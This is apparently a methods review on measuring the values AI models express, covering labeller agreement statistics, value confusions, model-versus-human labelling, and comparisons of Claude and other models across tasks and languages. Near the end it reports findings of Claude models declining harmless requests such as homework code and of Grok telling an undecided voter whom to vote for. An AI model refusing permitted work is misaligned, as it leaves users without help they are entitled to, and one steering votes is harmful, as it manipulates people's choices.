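They agree on 90 of the 100 replies, so raw agreement is 90%. But two people who each answered yes to a random 10% of replies would both say yes to 1% of them (0.1 × 0.1) and both say no to 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Chance alone would give 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two labellers, divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

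κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The modest 0.44 reflects the fact that the second person found humility in only five of the ten replies where the first person found it. For a value that each person found in half of the replies, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same raw agreement of 90% would give a kappa of 0.80.

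When a value is rare, a single label can also change kappa a lot. If the second person changed one shared yes to a no, raw agreement would fall only to 89%, but kappa would fall to 0.36.

The same effect appears in real labelling projects. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) themselves labelled 100 texts for each of 14 political science studies, using one category from each study. For commercial issues, they agreed 90% of the time on average, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.37. In all four studies where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, raw agreement was above 85% and corrected agreement was below 0.45. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracts the result from 1. Another chance-corrected measure, Fleiss' kappa, extends the correction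 to three or more labellers. On both measures, as on Cohen's kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Accepting labels and producing them

The best-known reliability figure for a bottom-up taxonomy is much higher than any of these. Huang and colleagues report that the values their model extracted from Claude's replies corresponded to human judgment in 98.8% of cases, equivalent to 79 approvals out of 80, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3 points either way. They used 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, since nobody could read the conversations in the main sample. Six reviewers shared the work. For each conversation, a reviewer thought of the values they would have named, then checked that the model's list covered these well and that its reasoning did not read too much or too little into the conversation.

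This tests whether people accept labels. Huang and colleagues acknowledge their lack of interrater reliability testing as a limitation, so the figure can't be compared with a kappa.

Accepting a list of values is easier than producing the same list independently, because a conversation usually supports many reasonable lists. Suppose a reply expresses twelve values that a careful reader would accept, and each labeller names four of them. Any such list would pass review, but two labellers who picked their four at random would share only 1.3 values on average (4 × 4 / 12). Reviewers also see the model's list and reasoning before they decide, which may make the list seem more natural. And they have to decide how close a match must be, for example whether "transparency" covers the "honesty" they had in mind.

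The other results of the same review fit this explanation. Reviewers approved 98.8% of the lists from the main prompt and the same share from the stricter prompt for stated values. The two prompts can give very different lists, as they did for the shortened cake title, and both lists can be acceptable under their own instructions. Approval therefore can't show that a second labeller would have produced either list. Approval was lowest, at 90.0%, for whether Claude supported, resisted or reframed the user's values, the only output that required choosing one option from a fixed set. Reviewers had particular trouble telling mild support from strong support.

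*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* shows how much measured agreement depends on the test used. Twelve people labelled 1,000 short Russian texts, with two people per text, each choosing the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values. Two language models had already assigned every text a reference label, which the people did not see. At least one of the two people chose the reference label for 95.0% of texts, and individual choices matched it 78.1% of the time. The two people chose the same value as each other for only 62.4% of texts (kappa 0.582), so the 95.0% figure alone would give an inflated impression of how well labellers agree.

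Acceptance can also be low when reviewers judge one label at a time, as with the empathy labels in Arora and colleagues' study. A reviewer given a list of four values may approve the whole list despite doubting one of them.

### Agreement between people on Schwartz's values

Several studies from 2026 had people apply Schwartz's ten values independently, which is the harder test. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, study whether the values models claim to hold appear in the advice they give. Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, asked six experts, including anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, to identify the leading values in 12 two-hour interviews with people in China. The experts chose from Schwartz's 58 more specific values, which the researchers then mapped to the ten. In STONIC,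 Chetvergov and colleagues' study of 35 model configurations, three people labelled 200 free-form answers from models as a check.

| Study | What people labelled | Their task | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakshit and colleagues | Text that models wrote about personal dilemmas | Mark each value present or absent | 0.75 |
| *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* | Short Russian texts | Choose one value | 0.58 |
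| Chetvergov and colleagues | Models' free answers | Mark each value present or absent | 0.42 |
| Kostina and colleagues | Long interviews | Name the leading values | 0.39 |

Agreement varies widely for a single set of categories, and much of the variation probably comes from differences between the texts. Rakshit and colleagues gave the models definitions of Schwartz's values before asking for advice, so the resulting text may express those values more plainly than ordinary replies do. A two-hour interview about a family's hopes and worries may hardly mention a value outright and can be interpreted in many ways.

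Selection also raised the figure for the Russian texts. Before people saw any of them, two language models labelled a pool of 43,165 texts. The models chose the same value for only 34% of these, or about 41% excluding texts for which the second model answered "none". The researchers kept only texts on which the models agreed, then took the 100 highest-scoring for each value. The kappa of 0.58 therefore measures agreement between people on relatively clear examples, and would probably be lower for unselected text.

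Even on clear examples, the two labellers often disagreed. When they chose the same value, it was the reference label in 611 of 624 cases. That is almost exactly the number expected if each labeller independently chose the reference label 78% of the time (0.78² = 0.61). If a small group of ambiguous texts had caused most of the disagreement, both labellers would have departed from the reference label on the same texts more often than they did. The disagreement looks more like individual variation around a shared reading, which majority votes with more labellers could reduce.

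The coefficients in the table are not strictly comparable, because chance agreement depends on the task. In Chetvergov and colleagues' check, people agreed on 73.8% of decisions, more than the 62.4% for the Russian texts, but their kappa was lower. Two people choosing among ten equally common values agree by chance only about 10% of the time, whereas chance agreement in Chetvergov and colleagues' data, where each value gets a separate yes-or-no decision, works out at about 55%. Merging or splitting categories also changes the chance level, so a kappa applies only to the version of the scheme it was measured on.

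Labellers disagreed more about whether a value was present than about its direction. In Chetvergov and colleagues' study, they could mark a value as absent, supported, opposed, or mentioned without a clear direction. Agreement on all four options was 0.403, barely lower than the 0.415 for presence alone. In Rakshit and colleagues' study, including direction raised agreement from 0.75 to 0.81. Labellers may disagree about whether a reply that recommends consulting a lawyer expresses security, for example, but once they agree that it does, they rarely disagree about whether the reply supports or opposes it.

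### Which values labellers confuse

Some disagreements are worse than others. Confusing benevolence with power is a bigger error than confusing it with universalism, because power is on the other side of Schwartz's circle while universalism is in the same region as benevolence. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* measured this by having 20 language models label the same 1,000 Russian texts. The models' first choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time, and their top three choices included it 89.2% of the time.

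The models' errors follow the circle fairly closely. Of the 6,153 wrong first choices, 50.9% were neighbors of the reference value on the circle and 6.4% were opposite values. Some of this pattern could arise without any sensitivity to meaning, since a model that overuses benevolence will make many benevolence errors whatever the text is about. To account for that, the researchers shuffled each model's wrong labels among its errors 10,000 times, preserving how many errors the model made on each value and how often it used each wrong label. In the shuffled data, neighbors made up only 24.4% of errors and opposite values made up 10.8%.

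Eight specific confusions recurred across models. The table gives four of the clearest, all between neighbors.

| Reference value | Value the models chose instead | Share of texts with that reference value | Share confused in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

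Stimulation and hedonism are each mistaken for the other, so the errors partly cancel when a researcher adds up the labels. The other three confusions run mostly in one direction, so their errors remain in the totals. The models label a demand for equal access as kindness to particular people, and following a rule as avoiding the harm that the rule prevents. Across all the texts, their labels overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. A study using these labels would therefore describe an AI model as somewhat more open to change than its text warranted.

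The models also confused security with power, another pair of neighbors, usually by mistaking protective control for dominance. They confused achievement with self-direction too, although these values are not neighbors. GLM-4.7-Flash labelled 41% of the achievement texts as self-direction. The career reply at the start was ambiguous between the same two values.

Individual models also make different errors. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. Two studies that each used one of these models as the labeller could report opposite results about the same replies. Errors were hardly more similar within a model family than between families, so knowing how one version labels texts does little to predict how the next version will.

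Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements between labellers alike. Weighted versions count two different labels as partial agreement if they are close, and Schwartz's circle gives a basis for deciding which labels are close. A bottom-up scheme has no circle, but its hierarchy could be used in a similar way, by treating two labels under the same parent as closer than two under different parents.

### Models compared with people

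Most studies of AI values use a language model as the labeller, so the model's agreement with people matters more in practice than agreement between people. But agreement between people still has to be measured first, because it sets a realistic standard for the model. If a model reaches a kappa of 0.40 with a person, that would look poor if two people reach 0.75 with each other, but about as good as one can expect if they reach 0.39.

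The automatic judge in Rakshit and colleagues' study agrees with people somewhat less than people agree with each other. GPT-4.1-mini first identifies the values in a text, and GPT-4.1 then decides whether the text encourages, discourages or neutrally discusses each one. On 240 examples, the judge's kappa against human labels was about 0.62, compared with 0.75 and 0.81 between people.

That gap affects how far to trust the study's main finding. In three of the four models, reasoning before answering lowered the match between stated and expressed values by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge labelled answers given with and without reasoning, so random errors would tend to hide such a difference rather than create one. But if the judge misses more values in the style of answer that follows reasoning, that alone could produce the difference. Checking its agreement with people separately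 for the two kinds of answer would show whether this happens.

Kostina and colleagues measured the human standard directly by comparing each expert's choices with the combined judgment of the other experts. They then scored four language models on how well the models recovered the experts' top three values. The score, F1, is the share of values in common when both lists contain three. The experts averaged 58.2 out of 100, and the best model, Qwen3, averaged 56.6. Three values drawn at random would score about 30, so both averages are closer to chance than they might seem. Qwen3 did much worse than the experts when the order of the values counted, scoring 37.1 against their 52.0. With only 12 interviews and large variation between them, the small difference in F1 is weak evidence that the model is equal to an expert, but the results show that disagreement among the experts left little room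 for a higher score.

A labeller should also be consistent with itself. Kostina and colleagues ran each model with eight combinations of prompt and interview length, with the transcript either whole or divided into segments. Alpha across prompt phrasings was about 0.55 for the two most consistent models and 0.13 for the least consistent, a version of DeepSeek. Part of the disagreement between a model and a person may therefore come from the wording of the instructions rather than from a consistent difference in how they read the text.

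Combining three models raised F1 by 8 to 10 points over the average of the individual models. Some of that gain presumably comes from outvoting the weakest model, which scored below the random baseline. But voting can't remove an error that all the models make, and all four assigned security much more often than the experts did. So a finding that AI models favor security would need to be checked against human labels.

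The broadest comparison of models and people is from outside value research. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 language models label texts that the researchers had already labelled themselves, using the same instructions. In the seven tasks where people agreed most, average alpha between people was 0.61, and agreement between models and people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding one older model. In the seven tasks where people agreed least, average alpha between people was 0.28, and agreement between models and people ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Models also disagreed with each other far more on the texts that people disagreed on.

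Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguity in the texts and the instructions causes much of the disagreement that researchers usually count as model error. They tested this by rewriting the instructions for one task with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and advice on mixed cases. Agreement between people, measured by alpha, rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with people, although two smaller models did worse with the longer instructions. Better instructions may also raise agreement in value research, where some studies give labellers only the names of the ten values.

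The comparison is a limited guide to values. Each task was a yes-or-no decision about one category, and most of the categories were topics such as taxes or fiscal policy. The category closest to a value was moral rhetoric, for which alpha between people was 0.46. Better instructions may also help less when the text is indirect. Kostina and colleagues' experts reached only 0.39 with a detailed list of 58 values.

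Agreement with people also depends on whose labels serve as the standard. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, the four best models matched the reference label at least as often as individual people did (78.4% to 85.9% of the time, compared with 78.1%). But language models had produced the reference labels, and the researchers had kept only texts on which those models agreed. Such texts may also be easy for other models to label for the same reasons, including some that have little to do with the value expressed.

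### Agreement between labelling models

STONIC gives the most detailed evidence on how far automatic labellers agree with each other. Chetvergov and colleagues, largely the same team that tested labellers on the Russian texts, took 5,144 situations from four existing collections, which cover social situations, everyday dilemmas, short moral choices, and conflicts over how to develop and use AI. They sent each of the 35 configurations 27,944 requests for ratings, choices, free answers and responses to a values questionnaire (the section on stability compares these formats). The four collections count equally in the results, although they range from 104 to 3,000 situations. When a model gives no usable answer or a labeller finds no value, the researchers record missing evidence rather than a neutral score.

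Ratings and choices can be compared without labels, but free answers must be labelled before they yield a value profile. Chetvergov and colleagues compared five labelling methods. Two of them first extract statements that seem to express a value. One then passes these to ValueLlama, a language model trained to judge whether a statement is relevant to a value and whether it supports or opposes it. The other passes them to a classifier trained on arguments that people had labelled with values. Two more methods apply this classifier directly to the answer, one sentence by sentence and the other as a whole. The fifth, FULCRA, estimates the strength of all ten values at once.

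The table compares four of the methods with the sentence-by-sentence classifier and three of them with the majority judgment of the people who labelled 200 answers. The last column shows the probability that a method gives a higher score to a value people found in an answer than to one they did not find, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Same top value as the sentence-by-sentence classifier | Match with people |
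|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the whole answer | 82.2% | – |
| Classifier on extracted statements | 58.8% | 0.784 |
| FULCRA | 32.1% | 0.893 (91 answers only) |
| ValueLlama on extracted statements | 31.3% | 0.585 |

FULCRA, the method closest to people's labels, chose the same top value as the sentence-by-sentence classifier in only a third of answers, partly because its two highest scores are usually almost tied, so its top value means little. It also finds several values in each answer, 3.5 on average. The agreement figures for people imply that they marked about a third of the ten values as present, which is close to FULCRA's average. Two methods that usually report one leading value may therefore agree with each other while missing most of the values people see in the text.

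The two methods that use extracted statements differ only in the final step, so comparing them isolates that step's effect. Their top values matched in only 29.5% of answers. In the overall profiles, universalism ranked first of the ten values with the classifier and second to last with ValueLlama. Chetvergov and colleagues read a sample of answers and found that the classifier often assigned universalism to statements about environmental responsibility, in which ValueLlama detected no value. They also read eight answers in which ValueLlama detected no value and the classifier detected a strong one, and all eight contained an explicit value statement.

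ValueLlama's weak match with human labels is surprising given its earlier results. Its developers had reported 90.0% accuracy in judging relevance on a 200-item test, and trained labellers had accepted more than 85% of the extracted statements. Chetvergov and colleagues point out that its developers did not train it to list every value present in a text, so the new test may be unfair to it. Even so, high accuracy on one task and high acceptance of its inputs did not predict how well it would match independent human labels on another task.

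Although the five methods often label single answers differently, they seem to rank models almost identically. Chetvergov and colleagues ranked 17 configurations with one labelling method, repeated the ranking with each of the other four, and found correlations of 0.966 to 0.988 with the original order. They warn against concluding from this that labelling errors cancel out over thousands of answers, and the way they calculated the ranking explains why.

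The ranking is based on how consistent a model is across formats and does not compare which values it expresses. The score is

S = 100 √(B × V)

where B measures how often a model's choices agree with its earlier ratings, and V measures how similar its value profiles are across formats, reduced when many answers lack a value. Only V depends on the labelling method. B comes directly from the model's behavior and is identical in all five rankings, so it pulls them toward the same order. The share of answers with usable labels, which enters V, is also similar across methods for a given model.

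Ranking the 17 configurations by their published B scores alone, without any value labels, gives a correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. The five methods could therefore have produced very similar rankings even if their labels had little in common.

The profiles are a better test, since they depend entirely on the labels. For a typical configuration, the rankings of the ten values correlated at 0.97 between the two direct uses of the classifier, 0.71 between ValueLlama and FULCRA, and 0.39 between ValueLlama and the classifier on the same extracted statements. ValueLlama and FULCRA named the same leading value for only about 9% of configurations, roughly what choosing at random would give. Averaging over many answers removes random errors, but not a consistent tendency to overlook universalism or find security too often.

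### Testing a bottom-up scheme

The acceptance check that Huang and colleagues carried out does not replace an independent test. Such a test is harder to set up for their taxonomy than for Schwartz's, partly because some of their value names overlap in meaning. Their list of the most common user values includes both "clarity" and "clear communication", and both "accuracy" and "precision". If two labellers chose different values from one of these pairs, they would count as disagreeing, although they had probably noticed the same thing. Measuring agreement over the 266 first-level categories would avoid most such cases.

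The sorting of labels into categories also needs testing, since the review of 80 conversations didn't cover it. Two labellers might agree that "patient autonomy" is present but disagree about whether it belongs with personal or protective values. Such a test would be easy to run, because Huang and colleagues have published the taxonomy, and people could sort a sample of the 3,307 labels into its categories without reading any private conversations.

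Most value labels are so rare that a random sample of 80 conversations will almost certainly contain no example of a particular one. Finding 30 examples of a value that occurs in 0.04% of conversations would take about 75,000 conversations. Researchers could instead collect conversations in which at least one labeller found the value and mix in others chosen at random. Because kappa depends on how common a value is in the sample, they should also report how often a second labeller agrees when the first says the value is present.

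The fixed list of 339 values in Anthropic's follow-up study suits this kind of test because a labeller only has to mark each value as present or absent. Several people, along with models from different developers, could label the same public conversations with that list and then with Schwartz's 19 values. Agreement between people would show how clear each set of categories is, and agreement between models and people would show whether automatic labelling is good enough to use with that set.

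## Discriminability: whether the categories tell models and contexts apart

A category can be reliable but useless for comparison. If every model expresses helpfulness in nearly every reply, labellers will agree that it is present, but the label won't help identify which model wrote the reply. To tell models or contexts apart, their profiles have to differ by more than noise. The two common ways to decide how much noise to expect can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data.

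### Detectable differences and noticeable ones

Suppose each conversation gets a score for caution. One model averages M₁ and another M₂, while single conversations scatter around those averages with standard deviation s. The effect size expresses the gap between the models in units of that scatter:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

A significance test instead compares the gap with the uncertainty in the two averages, which shrinks as the sample grows. With n independent conversations per model, the test statistic is

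z = d √(n/2)

and a value above 1.96 passes the usual 5% threshold. With enough conversations, any difference other than exactly zero will pass.

A user meets conversations one at a time, so the scatter matters more to her than the uncertainty in an average. If the scores of both models follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread, the chance that a random conversation with the first model scores higher than a random conversation with the second is

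P = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A result of 50% means no difference at all.

| Effect size d | Chance that the higher-scoring model's conversation is the more cautious | Conversations per model at which the difference passes the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.3% | 77,000 |
| 0.10 | 53% | 770 |
| 0.38 | 61% | 54 |
| 1.00 | 76% | 8 |

Studies of deployed models often have 100,000 conversations or more, enough to establish differences that no reader could find in a pair of replies.

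### When different tasks look like different values

A large, real difference between models can also come from how people use them rather than from their values. Suppose two models behave identically, each expressing authenticity in 20% of creative-writing conversations and 2% of coding conversations. If the first model's conversations are half creative writing and half coding, it expresses authenticity in 11% of them. If the second model's are one-tenth creative writing and the rest coding, its figure is 3.8%. The first model then appears to value authenticity almost three times as much, even though both would answer any given request in the same way. Deployment settings can have similar effects. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that context changes the values that evaluators attribute to the model itself.

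Huang and colleagues compared three Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet share eight of their ten most common values, and Claude 3 Opus shares six with each of them. The four values in Opus's top ten that neither Sonnet model shares are academic rigor, harm prevention, emotional authenticity and ethical boundaries. The labelling model also found helpfulness in only 10.5% of Opus's conversations, compared with 24.0% of 3.5 Sonnet's and 22.3% of 3.7 Sonnet's.

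But people used Opus for different work, most often writing academic papers and other scholarly content (17.2%), then creative writing (15.3%). These tasks could account for much of the academic rigor and emotional authenticity. Huang and colleagues therefore compared the models on the same two broad tasks. The table shows how often each model strongly supported or strongly resisted the values users expressed. The task rows for 3.5 Sonnet use the main sample, which came mostly from that model.

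| Response to the user's values | 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support, all tasks | 27.8% | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Strong support, creative writing | 40.2% | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| Strong support, software development | 12.5% | 15.6% | 10.2% |
| Strong resistance, all tasks | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Strong resistance, creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Strong resistance, software development | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

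Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus remains more "values-laden" after matching by task. This holds for support in creative writing, where the gap is even wider than it is across all tasks, but not for resistance. Opus resists users at least three times as often as the Sonnet models overall, but slightly less often than they do in both matched tasks. Its high overall rate must come from other kinds of work and may reflect what people asked for there.

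The value labels show a similar split. In creative writing, authenticity is at 8.9% for Opus and below 3% for either Sonnet model. In software development, the three models' lists are similar, though Opus's percentages are higher. Huang and colleagues interpret the higher percentages as Opus expressing values more often, but this is uncertain because the percentages within tasks seem to have a different base from the overall ones. In the main sample, helpfulness reaches only 9.0% in software development and 3.9% in creative writing, but more than 23% overall. If the percentages within tasks are shares of all value labels, higher percentages for the top values mean that Opus's labels are concentrated on fewer values.

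Matching at this level is also coarse. The system grouped each model's tasks separately, and "creative writing" can include both a birthday poem and a violent novel. Privacy rules limited the researchers to aggregated counts, so they could not match individual requests.

### How values are tied to tasks

Differences between tasks are much easier to find than differences between models. Huang and colleagues look for them with adjusted residuals, which compare how often a value and a task occur together with how often they would if the two were unrelated:

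rᵢⱼ = (Oᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ) / √(Eᵢⱼ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ))

Here O is the observed count, E is the expected count, and pᵢ and pⱼ are the overall shares of the value and the task. Suppose that, of 10,000 conversations, 500 involve requests for relationship advice and 100 include the value "healthy boundaries". If the two were unrelated, about five conversations would have both. If 40 have both, the residual is 35 / √(5 × 0.99 × 0.95), or about 16.

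Testing 3,307 values against one task at the ordinary threshold of 1.96 would produce about 165 false links by chance. Huang and colleagues raise the threshold to 4.33, which keeps the chance of even one false link near 5%. Many links are far above it. "Historical accuracy" has a residual of 24.55 with the analysis of controversial historical events, and "creative collaboration" has a residual of 20.73 with writing science fiction.

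Huang and colleagues take the first of these as the stronger association, but a residual depends on both the strength of a link and the amount of evidence for it. With 100,000 conversations in the same proportions as the example above, the residual would rise from 16 to 51, although "healthy boundaries" would still be eight times as common in relationship advice as expected. Common values and common tasks also get larger residuals for the same strength of association. Odds ratios describe strength more directly, and Huang and colleagues report them for links that pass the threshold. For instance, when Claude expresses "responsible gambling", the odds that it is mildly resisting the user are 490 times higher than when it does not express that value. They prefer residuals as the main measure because odds ratios become unstable when counts are small.

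Some of these links are close to automatic, because a label like "historical accuracy" already contains the topic. It would separate history from software whether or not Claude gives accuracy more weight in history. Merging it with "accuracy" and repeating the analysis would show whether the value differs between tasks or only its name does. Fine-grained labels have an advantage over Schwartz's ten values in any test of telling contexts apart, partly because some of them name the context.

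### Anthropic's four value axes

Anthropic's July 2026 study addresses the mixture problem with a balanced sample and statistical controls. Its 309,815 conversations, all involving subjective tasks, are split equally among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and among the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 for each pairing of model and language. According to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the conversations date from two weeks in May 2026 and Sonnet 4.6 did the labelling.

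The labelling model recorded which of the 339 merged values each conversation expressed, along with the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed. The analysis then used dimensionality reduction, a family of techniques for finding labels that tend to occur together. Warm replies are often also encouraging and positive, and less often rigorous and accurate, so one number can place a conversation between the two groups. These techniques typically give each value a weight on each axis and add up the weights of the values present.

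The table lists some of the values with the most weight at each end. Numerical positions, where Anthropic gives them, are in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations.

| Axis | Values with the most weight | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. caution | Accommodation, adaptability vs. responsible guidance, harm reduction | 0.14 to deference | 0.09 to deference | 0.24 to caution |
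| Warmth vs. rigor | Positive framing, encouragement vs. accuracy, transparency | 0.17 to warmth | 0.10 to rigor | Toward rigor |
| Depth vs. brevity | Nuance, critical thinking vs. brevity, compliance | 0.14 to brevity | 0.08 to brevity | 0.23 to depth |
| Candor vs. execution | Intellectual honesty, humility vs. results orientation, optimization | – | Toward execution | Toward candor |

On each axis, about 250 to 280 of the 339 values have below-average weights, so a small group accounts for most of the weight. These groups overlap across axes, since accommodation and respect for preferences have high weights for both deference and brevity, and transparency has a high weight for both rigor and candor.

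A position near the middle is ambiguous on two of the axes, depth versus brevity and candor versus execution. The Decoder reports that more deference usually came with less caution, and more warmth with less rigor, but that the same conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candor and execution. A conversation high in both candor and execution can therefore get the same position as one with neither.

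The controls for task, topic and user values matter because Claude often repeats users' values. In *Values in the Wild*, the residual between users expressing efficiency and Claude expressing it was 271, far above any of the links to tasks mentioned earlier. Without a control, a model with efficiency-minded users would look efficiency-minded too. But the control can also remove too much. If a warm first reply leads a user to talk about human connection, the model is partly responsible for that user value. Measuring only the values in the user's first message would avoid this.

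### How big the differences between Claude models are

On the first axis, Sonnet 4.6 is 0.14 standard deviations toward deference and Opus 4.7 is 0.24 toward caution, a gap of 0.38. If both models' conversation scores are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation in Φ(0.38/√2) = 61% of cases, and the two distributions overlap by about 85%. Differences among the three models account for only about 3% of the variance on the axis.

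The same gap of 0.38 is far too large to be sampling error. With about 103,000 conversations per model, the standard error of the difference is about 0.004, so the gap is more than 80 standard errors from zero. Anthropic accurately describes the differences as small compared with the variation between conversations, but detectable.

Repeated use could make the difference between the models easier to notice. If someone had 20 separate conversations with each model, there would be about an 89% chance that Opus 4.7 was more cautious on average. With 50 conversations each, the chance would be 97%. These figures assume that the conversations are independent, although one person's requests tend to resemble each other. To notice the difference, people would also have to keep a fair running average in their heads, which they probably don't.

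Smaller gaps don't support a ranking of the models. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.7 leans furthest toward rigor, but the published positions suggest that Opus 4.6 does. The models contributed equally to the overall mean, so their three positions on an axis should add up to about zero, as they do for deference versus caution and for depth versus brevity. That would put Opus 4.7 about 0.07 toward rigor, just behind Opus 4.6 at 0.10. Whichever order is correct, someone using only the model names to guess which of two random conversations is more rigorous would be right about 51% of the time.

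These small effects may understate how well the 339 values could distinguish the models. The procedure looks for the axes along which conversations vary most, which may not be those along which models differ most. The four axes also capture only about 15% of the variation left after the controls. A direct test would train a classifier to guess which of the three models wrote a conversation, first from its positions on the four axes and then from all 339 labels. Both versions would be tested on new conversations, where random guessing would be right a third of the time. Repeating the test with the same conversations relabelled using Schwartz's 19 values would show which scheme separates the models best, much as Ye and colleagues compared value systems by how well each predicted safety.

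### Differences between languages

The axes also separate languages, most clearly on warmth versus rigor and on candor versus execution. Claude leans furthest toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic and furthest toward rigor in English and Russian. It leans toward candor in Dutch and toward execution in Indonesian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

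The labelling model could be the source of the difference between languages. Anthropic associates warmth in Hindi and Arabic partly with polite language, and the model might count forms of address that any polite speaker would use as warmth. The Decoder reports that the researchers checked for this by translating 800 conversations into eight languages. If the labels change when only the language does, the labeller is responsible. This is the right kind of test, but translation can itself add or remove politeness, and Anthropic doesn't rule out some remaining bias.

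### Whether familiar impressions validate the axes

Anthropic notes that the profiles match what people already say about the models. Users have commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, and staff describe it as relatively transparent, honest and humble. Staff describe Opus 4.6 as brief. The launch post for Sonnet 4.6 called it warm, honest and prosocial. Anthropic takes this match as a sign that its method is "tracking something real about how the models actually behave".

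The match is some evidence for the labels, since there would be good reason to suspect them if Sonnet 4.6 had come out as the coldest model. The small effects don't make the impressions implausible, because a model's reputation draws on thousands of conversations.

Still, the argument is weak as validation. With three models, a random ordering would put the right one at the warm end a third of the time. Anthropic doesn't describe collecting impressions systematically, so there is no count of comments that didn't fit. One of its own examples, the description of Sonnet 4.6 as "warm", "honest" and "prosocial", fits only in part. The published profile leans toward warmth but not toward candor, and no axis clearly corresponds to "prosocial". The Decoder also notes that agreement with the company's own descriptions of its models is not an independent check.

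Even a perfect match would support the labels more than the choice of axes. If Sonnet 4.6 is warmer, many schemes with a category for warmth would show it. A stronger test would be to show people two models' replies to the same request, without naming the models, and ask which is more cautious or more rigorous. If their choices matched the models' positions on the four axes, and did so more closely than they matched the models' positions in a competing scheme, that would be evidence for these axes in particular.

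### Giving every model the same requests

Controls can't remove differences in use that nobody labelled. Researchers outside live deployment can avoid the problem by sending identical requests to every model. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) do this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, using the 3,307 values from *Values in the Wild*. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had language models write requests that set the two against each other. One request asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%. They also rewrote requests so that the user openly favors one value, and ended up with more than 410,000 requests.

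Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favoring it, and the researchers used the scale to score every response. They measured disagreement as the larger of two standard deviations:

D = max( SD of the twelve scores on value 1, SD of the twelve scores on value 2 )

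A D of at least 1.5 means that at least two models differ by three points or more, as when one strongly favors a value and another is neutral. In a varied set of 300,000 requests, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. The first figure is high partly because twelve models form 66 pairs, and a single odd response is enough for a request to count. Having each model answer the same request several times would show how much of the disagreement is ordinary variation within one model.

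Zhang and colleagues compared the models by having Claude 4 Opus name the values that set each response apart from the others, then matching these to the 26 second-level categories of *Values in the Wild*. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, Gemini emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency and technical excellence. Business effectiveness showed no clear pattern by developer, although some models expressed it 4.5 times as often as others.

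The 26 categories can thus tell different developers' models apart, but the method was designed to bring out differences. It used the requests on which models disagreed most, then extracted only what was distinctive in each response. These gaps can't be compared with the 0.38 between two Claude models in ordinary use, and they are probably much larger than a typical user would see.

Disagreement scores also don't show why a model differs from the others. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often differed from at least nine of the other eleven models. When Zhang and colleagues read examples, they found Grok telling an undecided voter whom to vote for, and Claude models declining harmless requests, such as code for a homework exercise.

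Disagreement among models is also related to how well they comply with published rules, a measure outside the value scores. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behavior. All five fell short or left compliance unclear on 1.1% of random requests and on 5.1% of the requests where they disagreed most. The three language models that judged compliance agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa 0.42), and much of their disagreement came from different readings of the rules.

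### LitmusValues: ranking values by choices

A smaller scheme shows more clearly which categories separate models. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce LitmusValues, a set of 16 value classes that includes truthfulness, privacy, care, justice and creativity. They took the classes mainly from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI, with theories of human values as a guide. The categories therefore describe what developers want from models, unlike schemes that start from Schwartz's theory or Claude's conversations.

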